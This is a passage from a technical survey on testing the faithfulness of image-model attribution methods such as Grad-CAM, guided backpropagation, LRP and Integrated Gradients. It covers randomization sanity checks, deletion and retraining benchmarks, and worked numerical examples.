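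For example, if two feature maps with two positions each, (4, 0) and (1, 3), have weights of 0.5 and −1, their weighted sum is (1, −3), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). Grad-CAM therefore highlights the first position and discards the evidence against the class at the second. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which produces a blurry region. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying this region by the guided backpropagation map.

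### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps from before and after. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't be showing what the network has learned.

They randomized an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input. They also tested small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. In a second version of the test, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. They measured the similarity of the heatmaps in several ways:

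- Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixel scores, either with their signs or as absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two maps patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) compares the directions of edges in the maps.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

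The difference comes from multiplying by the input. The background pixels around a digit are zero, so their scores are zero even when the gradient is random. The absolute values therefore trace the digit, even though the signs on it are random. Someone who looks only at the outline could mistake a random network's heatmap for a real explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training examples. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the labels were unrelated to its shape.

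Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that the original result for guided backpropagation was partly due to a bug, which had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. Their corrected maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. The maps therefore fail to reflect the later layers, which turn image features into a choice of class.

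### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explain how guided backpropagation can produce an image of the object without using the class. They start with an untrained network of one convolutional layer followed by a fully connected layer. The convolutional filters are random, and each covers a small patch of the image.

A patch with two pixels, (2, 0), and four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) illustrates the mechanism. Only the first two filters have positive weighted sums, so only they are active. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using positive coefficients. If both coefficients are 1, this gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch itself. The true gradient also allows negative coefficients, and with coefficients of 1 and −1 it would give (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch.

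With many random filters, the active ones point on average in the direction of the patch, whichever class the user asks about. Combining them across overlapping patches approximately recovers the image. DeconvNet also includes the inactive filters, and in the example all four filters cancel out if their coefficients are equal. Max-pooling changes this because it passes signals back only to the largest activations, which usually belong to active filters. In the experiments, DeconvNet produced noise on the simple random network, but a recognizable cat once Nie and colleagues added max-pooling.

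The small size of the filters also matters, because reconstructing a small patch takes fewer random filters than reconstructing a whole image. A convolutional layer with 64 filters recovered the cat better than a fully connected layer with 70,000 neurons, even though the fully connected network received a smaller image.

Many filters in a trained network respond to edges and other specific patterns, so guided backpropagation recovers only the patches of the image that contain these patterns. Nie and colleagues used 10,000 photographs to compare a trained VGG-16's heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes. The average difference was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed considerably, but the other two stayed almost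 the same.

The mathematical argument is weaker for trained networks than for random ones. It assumes that all neurons in the first fully connected layer have nearly the same backward map, and the support given is that the weights of two such neurons have similar distributions. The experiments are better evidence. In one, randomizing the fully connected layers left the guided backpropagation map nearly unchanged, while randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred it. This suggests that the map contains information about the network, but mainly about which patches its convolutional layers respond to.

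### Why some LRP maps stop depending on the class

Sixt and colleagues found that several LRP rules are also insensitive to the later layers, for a different reason. Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two neurons and uses the same matrix. The first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron passes 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B on the second.

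| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer mixes the relevances, and matrices without negative entries can't separate the two classes again. The product of the five matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same fixed vector. Changing the class or randomizing the last layer can then rescale the heatmap or flip its sign, but can't change its pattern. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices approach rank one under certain conditions, one of which is that no two columns of the limiting matrix are orthogonal.

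Negative entries can prevent this. If the shares were 2 and −1 for the first neuron, and −1 and 2 for the second, one layer would turn (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which are farther apart than before. But a few negative entries may not be enough, as the tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 showed:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | No convergence, since it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks |
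| DeepLIFT | No convergence, since positive and negative contributions affect each other |
| α = 1, β = 0, also used in deep Taylor decomposition | Strong convergence |
| α = 2, β = −1 | Convergence, despite some negative entries |
| α = 5, β = −4 | Weaker on VGG-16, still considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Convergence only in the convolutional layers |

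The last row resembles the composites that many people use. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the composite's heatmap, but mostly by making some areas stronger and others weaker, while the details within each area stayed similar. On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem. The proof doesn't cover the gamma rule, which allows negative entries, but a large γ makes the rule close to α = 1, β = 0 and should cause the same problem.

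Sixt and colleagues measured convergence directly by sending pairs of random relevance vectors backward through the network and computing the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means that both vectors have the same direction. They used 200 images and five random vectors for each. Apart from the basic rule and DeepLIFT, almost every modified method they tested reached at least 0.99. For the α = 1, β = 0 rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on a six-layer network. This counts against the suggestion by Arras, Osman and Samek that the problem might apply mainly to very deep networks.

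Sixt and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. When they computed heatmaps for a random class instead of the correct one, the converging methods produced almost identical maps, with an SSIM close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the α = 1, β = 0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT's heatmaps change when the network's weights are randomized, as do those of methods that leave the gradient unmodified.

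Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because standard test images usually contain a single object. They also point out that some uses may not require sensitivity to the later layers. For example, local features of a brain scan may be enough to show signs of Alzheimer's disease if nothing in the scan supports a competing diagnosis.

### Are the randomization tests fair?

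Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped invent LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that these tests should not be used to rank methods. On three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs, they replaced the regions each method scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which nearly reverses the order from the randomization test.

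One reason is that SSIM rewards noise. For two heatmaps A and B, it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated static, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients benefit from this, because their graininess lowers the similarity whether or not the network has changed.

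Randomization from the top also leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap must give it a score near zero before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that LRP still gave low scores to the surface of a lake and high scores to the outline of a fish.

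Strongly active neurons also tend to stay important when weights are randomized. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into the same neuron through random weights. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. This calculation covers only one neuron, but it shows why heatmaps can still outline the object when the upper layers are random.

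In residual networks, skip connections carry information around a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The part of the LRP heatmap that had passed through the skip connection also hardly changed. The heatmap as a whole stayed similar because the network itself had changed little.

These are good reasons not to treat a lower similarity as a better result. But they don't address the experiment in which Sixt and colleagues produced heatmaps for two classes from the same trained network, because that experiment involves no randomization. Guided backpropagation's success in the blurring test doesn't address it either. In a photograph with one main object, blurring the object would probably lower the correct class's score even if the heatmap had been drawn without reference to the class.

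The choice of task can also change whether a method passes a sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked different for a random network, so both passed. Perhaps the convolutional layers had learned to filter out the irrelevant object, and guided backpropagation would show this filtering. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly proposes that maps from altered backward passes represent the input information used in a decision and should not be read as scores for the inputs.

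### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), by Hedström and colleagues, proposes two repairs. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomization test") reduces the effect of noise through sampling. Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and reports the relative increase after all the weights have been randomized:

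(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. A method that always returns noise scores near zero because its map was already as complex before randomization, so noise no longer gets the best score. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023), an earlier version of this work, reported that both variants made the test more reliable. But Efficient MPRT randomizes every layer at once, so a method that depends on the early layers and ignores the last one could still pass. It can therefore supplement the comparison of two classes but not replace it.

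Later studies have adopted some of these changes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses Efficient MPRT on satellite and aerial images and also compares target and non-target classes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the original top-down test to 565 images but leaves out SSIM because of objections by Binder and colleagues.

A result in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) supports the point that a heatmap can stay similar for good reasons after a layer is randomized. The paper's method treats the model as a black box and uses only the changes in its outputs when parts of the image are masked. Randomizing any one of three layers reduced the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after to about 0.1, but randomizing a fourth layer alone left it at 0.92. A black-box method can't bypass a layer, so this layer probably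 had little effect on how the outputs responded to the masks.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a heatmap at all. A pass then shows that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way, which is also true of many bad explanations. A failure is more informative if the tester has confirmed that the output changed, because it shows that the heatmap can't explain the part that changed, such as why the network scored one class above another. The same heatmap may still show where the network detected usable features. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, guided backpropagation had the best average rank of 11 methods on skin images for two of the three networks.

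### Explaining the model or the data

PatternNet and PatternAttribution alter the backward pass to separate signal from noise. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues developed them after arguing that LRP, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet explain even a linear model incorrectly when its input contains noise. Suppose that one microphone records a voice s together with traffic noise n, and a second microphone records only the traffic:

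x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n
y = x₁ − x₂ = s

The model recovers the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first. If the voice is s = 3 and the noise is n = 2, the input is (5, 2) and the output is 3. The gradient is (1, −1), and gradient times input is (5, −2). The second microphone records none of the voice, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's because it cancels the noise.

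The pattern methods estimate how each input varies with the neuron's output in the training data. For a neuron with weights w and inputs whose covariance matrix is C, the pattern is

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

If the voice and the noise are uncorrelated, Cw is (Var(s), 0) and wᵀCw is Var(s), so the pattern a is (1, 0). In the backward pass, PatternNet replaces the weights with the pattern, while PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern. Starting from the output of 3, both give (3, 0). If the model doubled its output to 6, the pattern would be (0.5, 0). PatternNet would still return the voice, (3, 0), but PatternAttribution would return the voice's contribution to the output, (6, 0).

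Whether x₂ should get a score of zero depends on what you want to know. Zero correctly indicates that the second microphone contains no trace of the voice. But if someone unplugged that microphone, x₂ would become zero and the output would rise from 3 to 5, which the gradient times input score of −2 predicts exactly. The gradient describes the model faithfully and is misleading only if you read it as a guide to where the voice is.

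The pattern scores can also change while the model stays the same, because they depend on the data used to estimate the pattern. If x₁ and x₂ were unrelated recordings with equal variance, the pattern would be (0.5, −0.5), and PatternAttribution would give (1.5, 1.5) for the same input and output.

A score of zero for the second recording can be too simple even as a statement about the data. That recording alone contains no information about the voice, but it is useful alongside the first because it shows how much of the first is noise. Conditional Shapley values account for this. If the voice and the noise follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, x₁ gets 2.75 and x₂ gets 0.25.

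In deep networks, the pattern methods also tend to converge to a single heatmap. Multiplying by C pulls every pattern toward the direction in which the data vary most, so the patterns of different neurons become similar. Sixt and colleagues observed this in almost all layers of VGG-16. They could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge, and they tested only one set of patterns, but in those tests randomizing the last layer changed only the sign of the PatternAttribution heatmap.

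## How is faithfulness tested on image models, and which methods do best?

Faithfulness tests usually change the image while keeping the network fixed, to check whether the scores match the pixels' effect on the output. If a region has a high score, removing it should lower the output. These tests differ from randomization tests, which change the network and check whether the heatmap changes too. Researchers have not agreed on a standard faithfulness test, and a method that comes first on one can come last on another.

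### The deletion test

A deletion test ranks the parts of an image by their attribution, removes them one after another starting with the highest, and records the output after each step. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, summarized the results as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0, …, L

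Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, and L is the total number of removals. The final score is an average over many images. A high score means the output fell early and far.

In the running example, the output at (2, 1) is 3, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (6, −3), so x₁ is removed first. Setting x₁ to zero takes the output to −1, and setting x₂ to zero as well takes it to 0. The drops are 0, 4 and 3, so the AOPC is 7/3, or about 2.33. If x₂ were removed first, the output would rise to 6 before reaching 0, and the AOPC would be (0 − 3 + 3)/3 = 0. Scores that rank x₁ first therefore do better on this test. The input gradient, (3, −3), also ranks x₁ first, but a saliency map shows absolute values, so the two inputs tie and the result depends on which one the program removes first.

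Removing an input means replacing it with another value, which acts like a second baseline. With a baseline of (0, 4), Integrated Gradients gave (1.43, 5.57), which ranks x₂ first. The table shows the AOPC for both orders and both replacements.

| Values that replace the inputs | x₁ removed first | x₂ removed first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.33 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 3.67 | 5.33 |

Each version of Integrated Gradients scores best on the test that replaces removed pixels with that version's own baseline. A benchmark that replaces removed pixels with black may likewise favor methods that use black to represent missing information.

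Samek and colleagues compared LRP, DeconvNet and gradient maps on about 5,000 photographs each from SUN397, ImageNet and MIT Places. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, covering 15.7% of each image after 100 steps. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and DeconvNet was generally second.

The result helped establish LRP, but the comparison put the gradient at a disadvantage. Unlike LRP scores, the gradient maps had no signs, so a square could rank highly because it contained strong evidence against the class, and removing such a square raises the output. A comparison with gradient times input, which is also signed, would have shown whether LRP's rules added anything beyond the signs. Several of the researchers had also helped invent LRP.

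### Checking the size of the scores

A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test called sensitivity-n that also uses the size of the scores. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n inputs, their scores add up to the drop in output from setting those inputs to zero. When n is the total number of inputs, this is completeness with a zero baseline.

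The scores (6, −3) satisfy the condition for n = 2 in the running example, because removing both inputs lowers the output by 3. They fail for n = 1, because removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 4, not 6. The scores (4, −3) satisfy the condition for n = 1 but add up to 1 instead of 3, and no pair of scores satisfies it for both values of n. Scores can satisfy the condition for every n only if each input has the same effect whichever other inputs are present, as in a linear model.

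No method can achieve a perfect result on real networks, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For each value of n they tested, up to about 80% of the inputs, they drew 100 random sets of n inputs and calculated the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in output. They did this on several image classifiers and a text classifier.

Leave-one-out scores, which record the effect of removing each input alone, correlate perfectly at n = 1 by construction. They were also good at finding the few most important inputs. But their correlation fell as the sets grew, because they don't measure how inputs act together. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results, which suggests that DeepLIFT, the faster of the two, is often an adequate substitute. On some networks, gradient times input did about as well as either, so the slope at the input must have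 been close to the average slope along the path.

So even in this one test, the best method depends on n. The random sets are also spread over the whole image and almost never remove a complete object, which limits what the test can show about heatmaps of objects.

### Lost evidence or a strange image?

The main objection to deletion tests is that the network may be reacting to an unnatural image. Covering parts of a photograph with dozens of gray squares removes some evidence, but it also adds many sharp edges that no camera would produce. This objection led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms instead.

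Suppose that two pixels have the same value in every training image. The networks

y = x₁
y = x₁ + 5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

then agree on all natural images. At (1, 1) both give 1. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the first at 1 but raises the second to 6. Training had no reason to prevent this jump, because the situation never came up. A deletion test on the second network would reward a heatmap for anticipating an accident.

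One can reply that the jump is a real property of the second network and that a faithful description should include it. This is a good reply if we want to know how a classifier behaves when dirt covers part of a camera lens, but it is less convincing if we want to know which evidence supported the prediction for an intact photograph.

Blurring a region avoids hard edges but leaves its colors and rough shapes, so some of the evidence remains. A flat gray patch removes more of the evidence but looks less natural.

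### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed the objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a procedure called remove and retrain (ROAR). They computed a heatmap for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average color, and trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, low accuracy probably means that the removed pixels contained information needed for classification. They repeated this with larger shares of pixels, up to 90%, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

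As a baseline, a network retrained on images with 90% of their pixels removed at random still classified 63.5% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.7% when no pixels were removed. Most of the information needed to classify a photograph evidently remains in a tenth of its pixels. A network that has not been retrained does far worse on these images, so its unfamiliarity with them must cause much of the drop in an ordinary deletion curve.

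Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. Plain SmoothGrad averaging did not help, even though it required many more heatmaps. Only two forms of averaging, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives 0, while the other two both give 9. The successful methods give high scores to pixels to which the output is strongly sensitive in either direction. LRP was not among the methods tested.

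These results are hard to reconcile with the blurring test in the 2022 critique of randomization tests, where guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Part of the explanation is that ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels. It therefore measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain for any network that could learn to use it, rather than how well the heatmap explains the original network.

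The difference matters when an image contains the same information twice. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the network computes y = x₁, then (1, 0) is a faithful attribution. But a network retrained without x₁ can learn to use x₂ and be just as accurate, so under ROAR the attribution would appear to have missed what was important. Natural images are full of such repetition, since neighboring pixels resemble each other and a dog's head and its paws both indicate a dog.

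*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified another problem. The pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. If a heatmap traces a ship perfectly, removing those pixels leaves a ship-shaped gray hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognize. Accuracy then stays high, and the heatmap gets a worse score because it is precise.

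Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to detect and needs no retraining. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, counting the four direct neighbors at 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones at 1/12 each, and adds a little noise. If the direct neighbors have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise is added. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

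With ROAR, the ranking of methods could depend on whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. ROAD made the two rankings more consistent and cut computing time by up to 99%. Consistency is desirable, but consistent rankings can still be wrong. A large hole filled by ROAD becomes a smooth patch, which is less conspicuous than a gray one but still unusual in a photograph.

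### Do gradients mark the useful features?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used a variant of retraining to test the assumption behind saliency maps, that large gradients mark the features that distinguish the classes. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, they masked all but the pixels with the largest gradients in one version of the images and all but those with the smallest in another, then trained a new network on each version. If the assumption holds, the network trained on the pixels with the largest gradients should be more accurate.

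The difference in accuracy was often close to zero or negative for networks with standard training. It was positive for networks with adversarial training, which learn from images slightly altered to cause mistakes. The same kind of heatmap can therefore be informative for one network but not for another with the same architecture.

To find out why, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block, either the top or the bottom, contains a handwritten digit, and the other contains a fixed pattern unrelated to the class. Networks with standard training classified the digits correctly, yet their gradients were often large on both blocks. This effect disappeared when the digit was always in the same block. Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage, because features that matter in other images leak into the gradient for this one.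 They also proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task for a network with one hidden layer.

Suppose a network computes y = a + b, where a and b are the evidence in the top and bottom blocks of an image. For an image with its digit at the top, (a, b) = (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). The empty block has the same derivative as the digit because the network must respond to a digit in either block. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since placing a digit in the empty block would change the output. It is misleading only as an account of what the network used in this image. Gradient times input gives (1, 0), but it would not solve the problem for the real dataset, where the uninformative block has nonzero pixels.

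Adversarial training reduced the leakage, but it produces a different classifier, often with lower accuracy on ordinary images, so it can't be used to explain an existing one.

### Tests with known answers

Another way to avoid the problems of removal is to build a task in which the relevant pixels are known in advance. Arras, Osman and Samek tested LRP on such a benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, which asks questions about artificial scenes of colored cubes, spheres and cylinders. For a question such as "What color is the small cube?", the scene generator provides the exact outline of the cube. The benchmark has roughly 40,000 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones.

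Arras and colleagues scored the heatmaps in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies inside the object's outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains. Suppose an object covers two pixels with scores of 0.5 and 0.1, and the two background pixels score 0.3 and 0.1. The mass accuracy is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. The two highest scores are 0.5 and 0.3, and only the first is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

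LRP with the α = 1, β = 0 rule was among the best methods on both measures, and well ahead of the plain gradient. The test removes no pixels, so the result can't be an artifact of strange images. It does rest on the assumption that the network used only the object in question. High accuracy on the questions makes this plausible, but a network could identify a cube from one edge and its shadow, and a faithful heatmap would then score poorly. Sixt and Landgraf also found with the same rule that a heatmap can mark the right object and still look the same for a wrong answer.

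LRP's best-known success on images was exposing a flaw in a classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes local image patterns. It recognized horses about as well as a neural network did. For many horse pictures, however, the LRP heatmaps were concentrated on a line of text in the corner that named the source website, rather than on the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had this tag, including pictures in the test set, so the classifier's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

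The researchers then removed the tag from the images, and the classifier no longer recognized the horses. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier detected a horse. LRP had suggested where to look, but these edits proved that the classifier relied on the tag. To make such discoveries less dependent on luck, the researchers also grouped similar heatmaps automatically, so that a person could inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images.

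The case is weaker evidence for LRP in general than a controlled test would be. It shows that LRP can reveal a flaw, but not how many flaws it misses or how often it points to a flaw that isn't there. Nobody recorded how the gradient or Integrated Gradients would have done on the same search. The source tag was also an easy flaw to find, since it was small, always in much the same place, and obviously irrelevant once someone had noticed it.

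Experiments with planted cues can supply these missing figures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some networks on images in which a tag, a stripe or a blurred background gave away the class, and others without such a cue. The methods they tested were of little help in finding the cue when the person looking at the heatmaps did not know what to look for, especially if the cue was diffuse, like blur. Some heatmaps also highlighted the suspicious feature in networks that did not rely on it. Finding one real source tag doesn't reveal either kind of error.

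In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues reassigned image labels at random and then added a visible change, such as a watermark, that depended on the new label. The original content could no longer predict the label, so a network could be highly accurate only by using the change. Yet the heatmaps often gave the changed region only part of the attribution. The correct attribution is known in this experiment, but a network that relies only on a watermark may be easier or harder to explain than one that combines hundreds of weak cues.

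### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons include more methods and newer networks. The 2026 benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues covers 11 methods, but not LRP, on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. It uses both deletion and insertion, which starts from an image without information and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the network's output as pixels are removed or restored, so a good method has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table shows some results for 5,000 ImageNet images. The average ranks combine six measures, and lower is better.

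| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Average rank, ResNet-50 | Average rank, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 9.50 | 8.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 5.67 | 5.17 |
| Guided IG (a variant with a different path) | 0.279 | 0.038 | 6.33 | 4.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 3.83 | 8.67 |
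| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 4.50 | 3.33 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranked first of 11 methods at insertion but last at deletion. Guided IG ranked first at deletion and seventh at insertion. This is probably because Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, and restoring one brings back a recognizable object. Deleting scattered pixels covers the image in specks that quickly disrupt the network's prediction. If so, the deletion scores partly reflect the strangeness of the altered images, which Hooker and colleagues tried to eliminate.

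Guided backpropagation had the best average rank on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-Base, a vision transformer. On ViT-Base, its insertion and deletion scores were identical to those of the input gradient. Guided backpropagation differs from the input gradient only at ReLUs, and vision transformers normally use a smoother activation function, so the two methods were probably equivalent on this model. A ranking from convolutional networks can therefore fail to hold on transformers simply because a method depends on ReLUs.

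The average ranks count one result twice, because two of the six measures, PIC and AIC, have the same values in every row. Counting it once leaves guided backpropagation first on ResNet-50, with an average rank of 3.8, but moves Grad-CAM from second place to a tie for third. The average also includes sensitivity, which measures how stable a heatmap is under small changes to the image, and an unfaithful heatmap can be perfectly stable.

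The ranking also depends on the type of image. With ResNet-50, the plain gradient had the worst average rank on ImageNet but the best on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. Its lead on PathMNIST was small, and occlusion, which masks one square at a time, would rank first if the duplicated measure were counted only once. On two of the other medical sets, the ResNet-50 classifier assigned every test image to the same class, so the heatmaps could not explain any real decision.

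### How the settings of LRP affect its score

LRP's ranking depends on its settings. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026) ran deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny. The gamma rule became less faithful when γ was too small, and the alpha-beta rule became less faithful when its negative part was too large. In one example, which used a picture of a tricycle and SwinV2-Tiny, they considered γ = 10 too low and γ = 1,000 appropriate. The VGG-16 composite described earlier used γ = 0.25, and only in the lower layers.

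A small γ can produce very large relevance scores. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −12, which sum to −2. With a ReLU, the neuron would output zero and receive no relevance. Smoother activation functions let a small negative value through, so the neuron then has relevance to divide. With γ = 0.25, the positive contribution becomes 12.5, and dividing by the new sum of 0.5 gives shares of 25 and −24 times the neuron's relevance. With γ = 1,000, the shares are about 1.001 and −0.001 times its relevance. The larger γ prevents the very large scores, but it also removes nearly all the evidence against the output.

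A large γ can also make heatmaps nearly the same for every class, the problem described in the previous section. On photographs with one main object, this barely worsens the deletion test score. The setting that scores best on a deletion test may therefore be bad at explaining why the network chose one class over another.

The main result of the same work concerns heatmaps averaged over altered copies of an image, as in SmoothGrad. Binder and colleagues calculated how widely the scores can vary, because a narrower range means that fewer copies are needed for a stable average. If the output starts with a relevance of 1, every score from the α = 1, β = 0 rule lies between 0 and 1. By a standard inequality, 185 copies are enough to bring the average for any one pixel within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability. For the α = 2, β = −1 rule, the bound on the range grows with depth and reaches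 786,432 for ten layers, although actual scores may stay far below this. Unlike the corresponding bound for the gradient, neither bound depends on the size of the network's weights.

They checked this by comparing averages over two separate sets of altered copies. With 25 noisy copies on ResNet-50, the typical distance between the two averages was 447 times as large for squared gradients as for the α = 1, β = 0 rule. Most of this difference came from the scale of the scores. When they rescaled every average to the same length, the α = 1, β = 0 rule's advantage fell to a factor of about 2, and the α = 2, β = −1 rule no longer had an advantage over squared gradients.

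Faster convergence reduces the computation needed for averaging, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same picture would converge immediately. Binder and colleagues regard the independence from weight size as a form of robustness and suggest that it explains why LRP changes so little when weights are randomized. Sixt and colleagues treated this insensitivity as a defect.

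### When the measure defines the winner

Mehrpanah and colleagues object that scores based on removing pixels depend on the replacement and the order of removal. They propose measuring faithfulness without removing anything. Their measure starts from the spatial frequencies in a heatmap, where fine grain has a high frequency and broad patches a low one. The expected frequency of a heatmap is

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

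where S(ω) is the power of the heatmap at frequency ω. If a gradient map has a power of 6 at frequency 1 and 4 at frequency 10, its expected frequency is 46. If smoothing cuts the second power to 1, the figure falls to 16. The difference of 30 is the explanation gap, and a larger gap means that the smoothed map describes a function further from the original network.

By this definition, the plain gradient has no explanation gap, so no method can be more faithful. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, the plain gradient came last on the same kind of network. These results are compatible because the gap measures how much a method departs from the exact local slope, while deletion and insertion measure the effect of large changes to the image. The gap also ignores location, since a mirror image of a heatmap has the same expected frequency but highlights the wrong side of the photograph.

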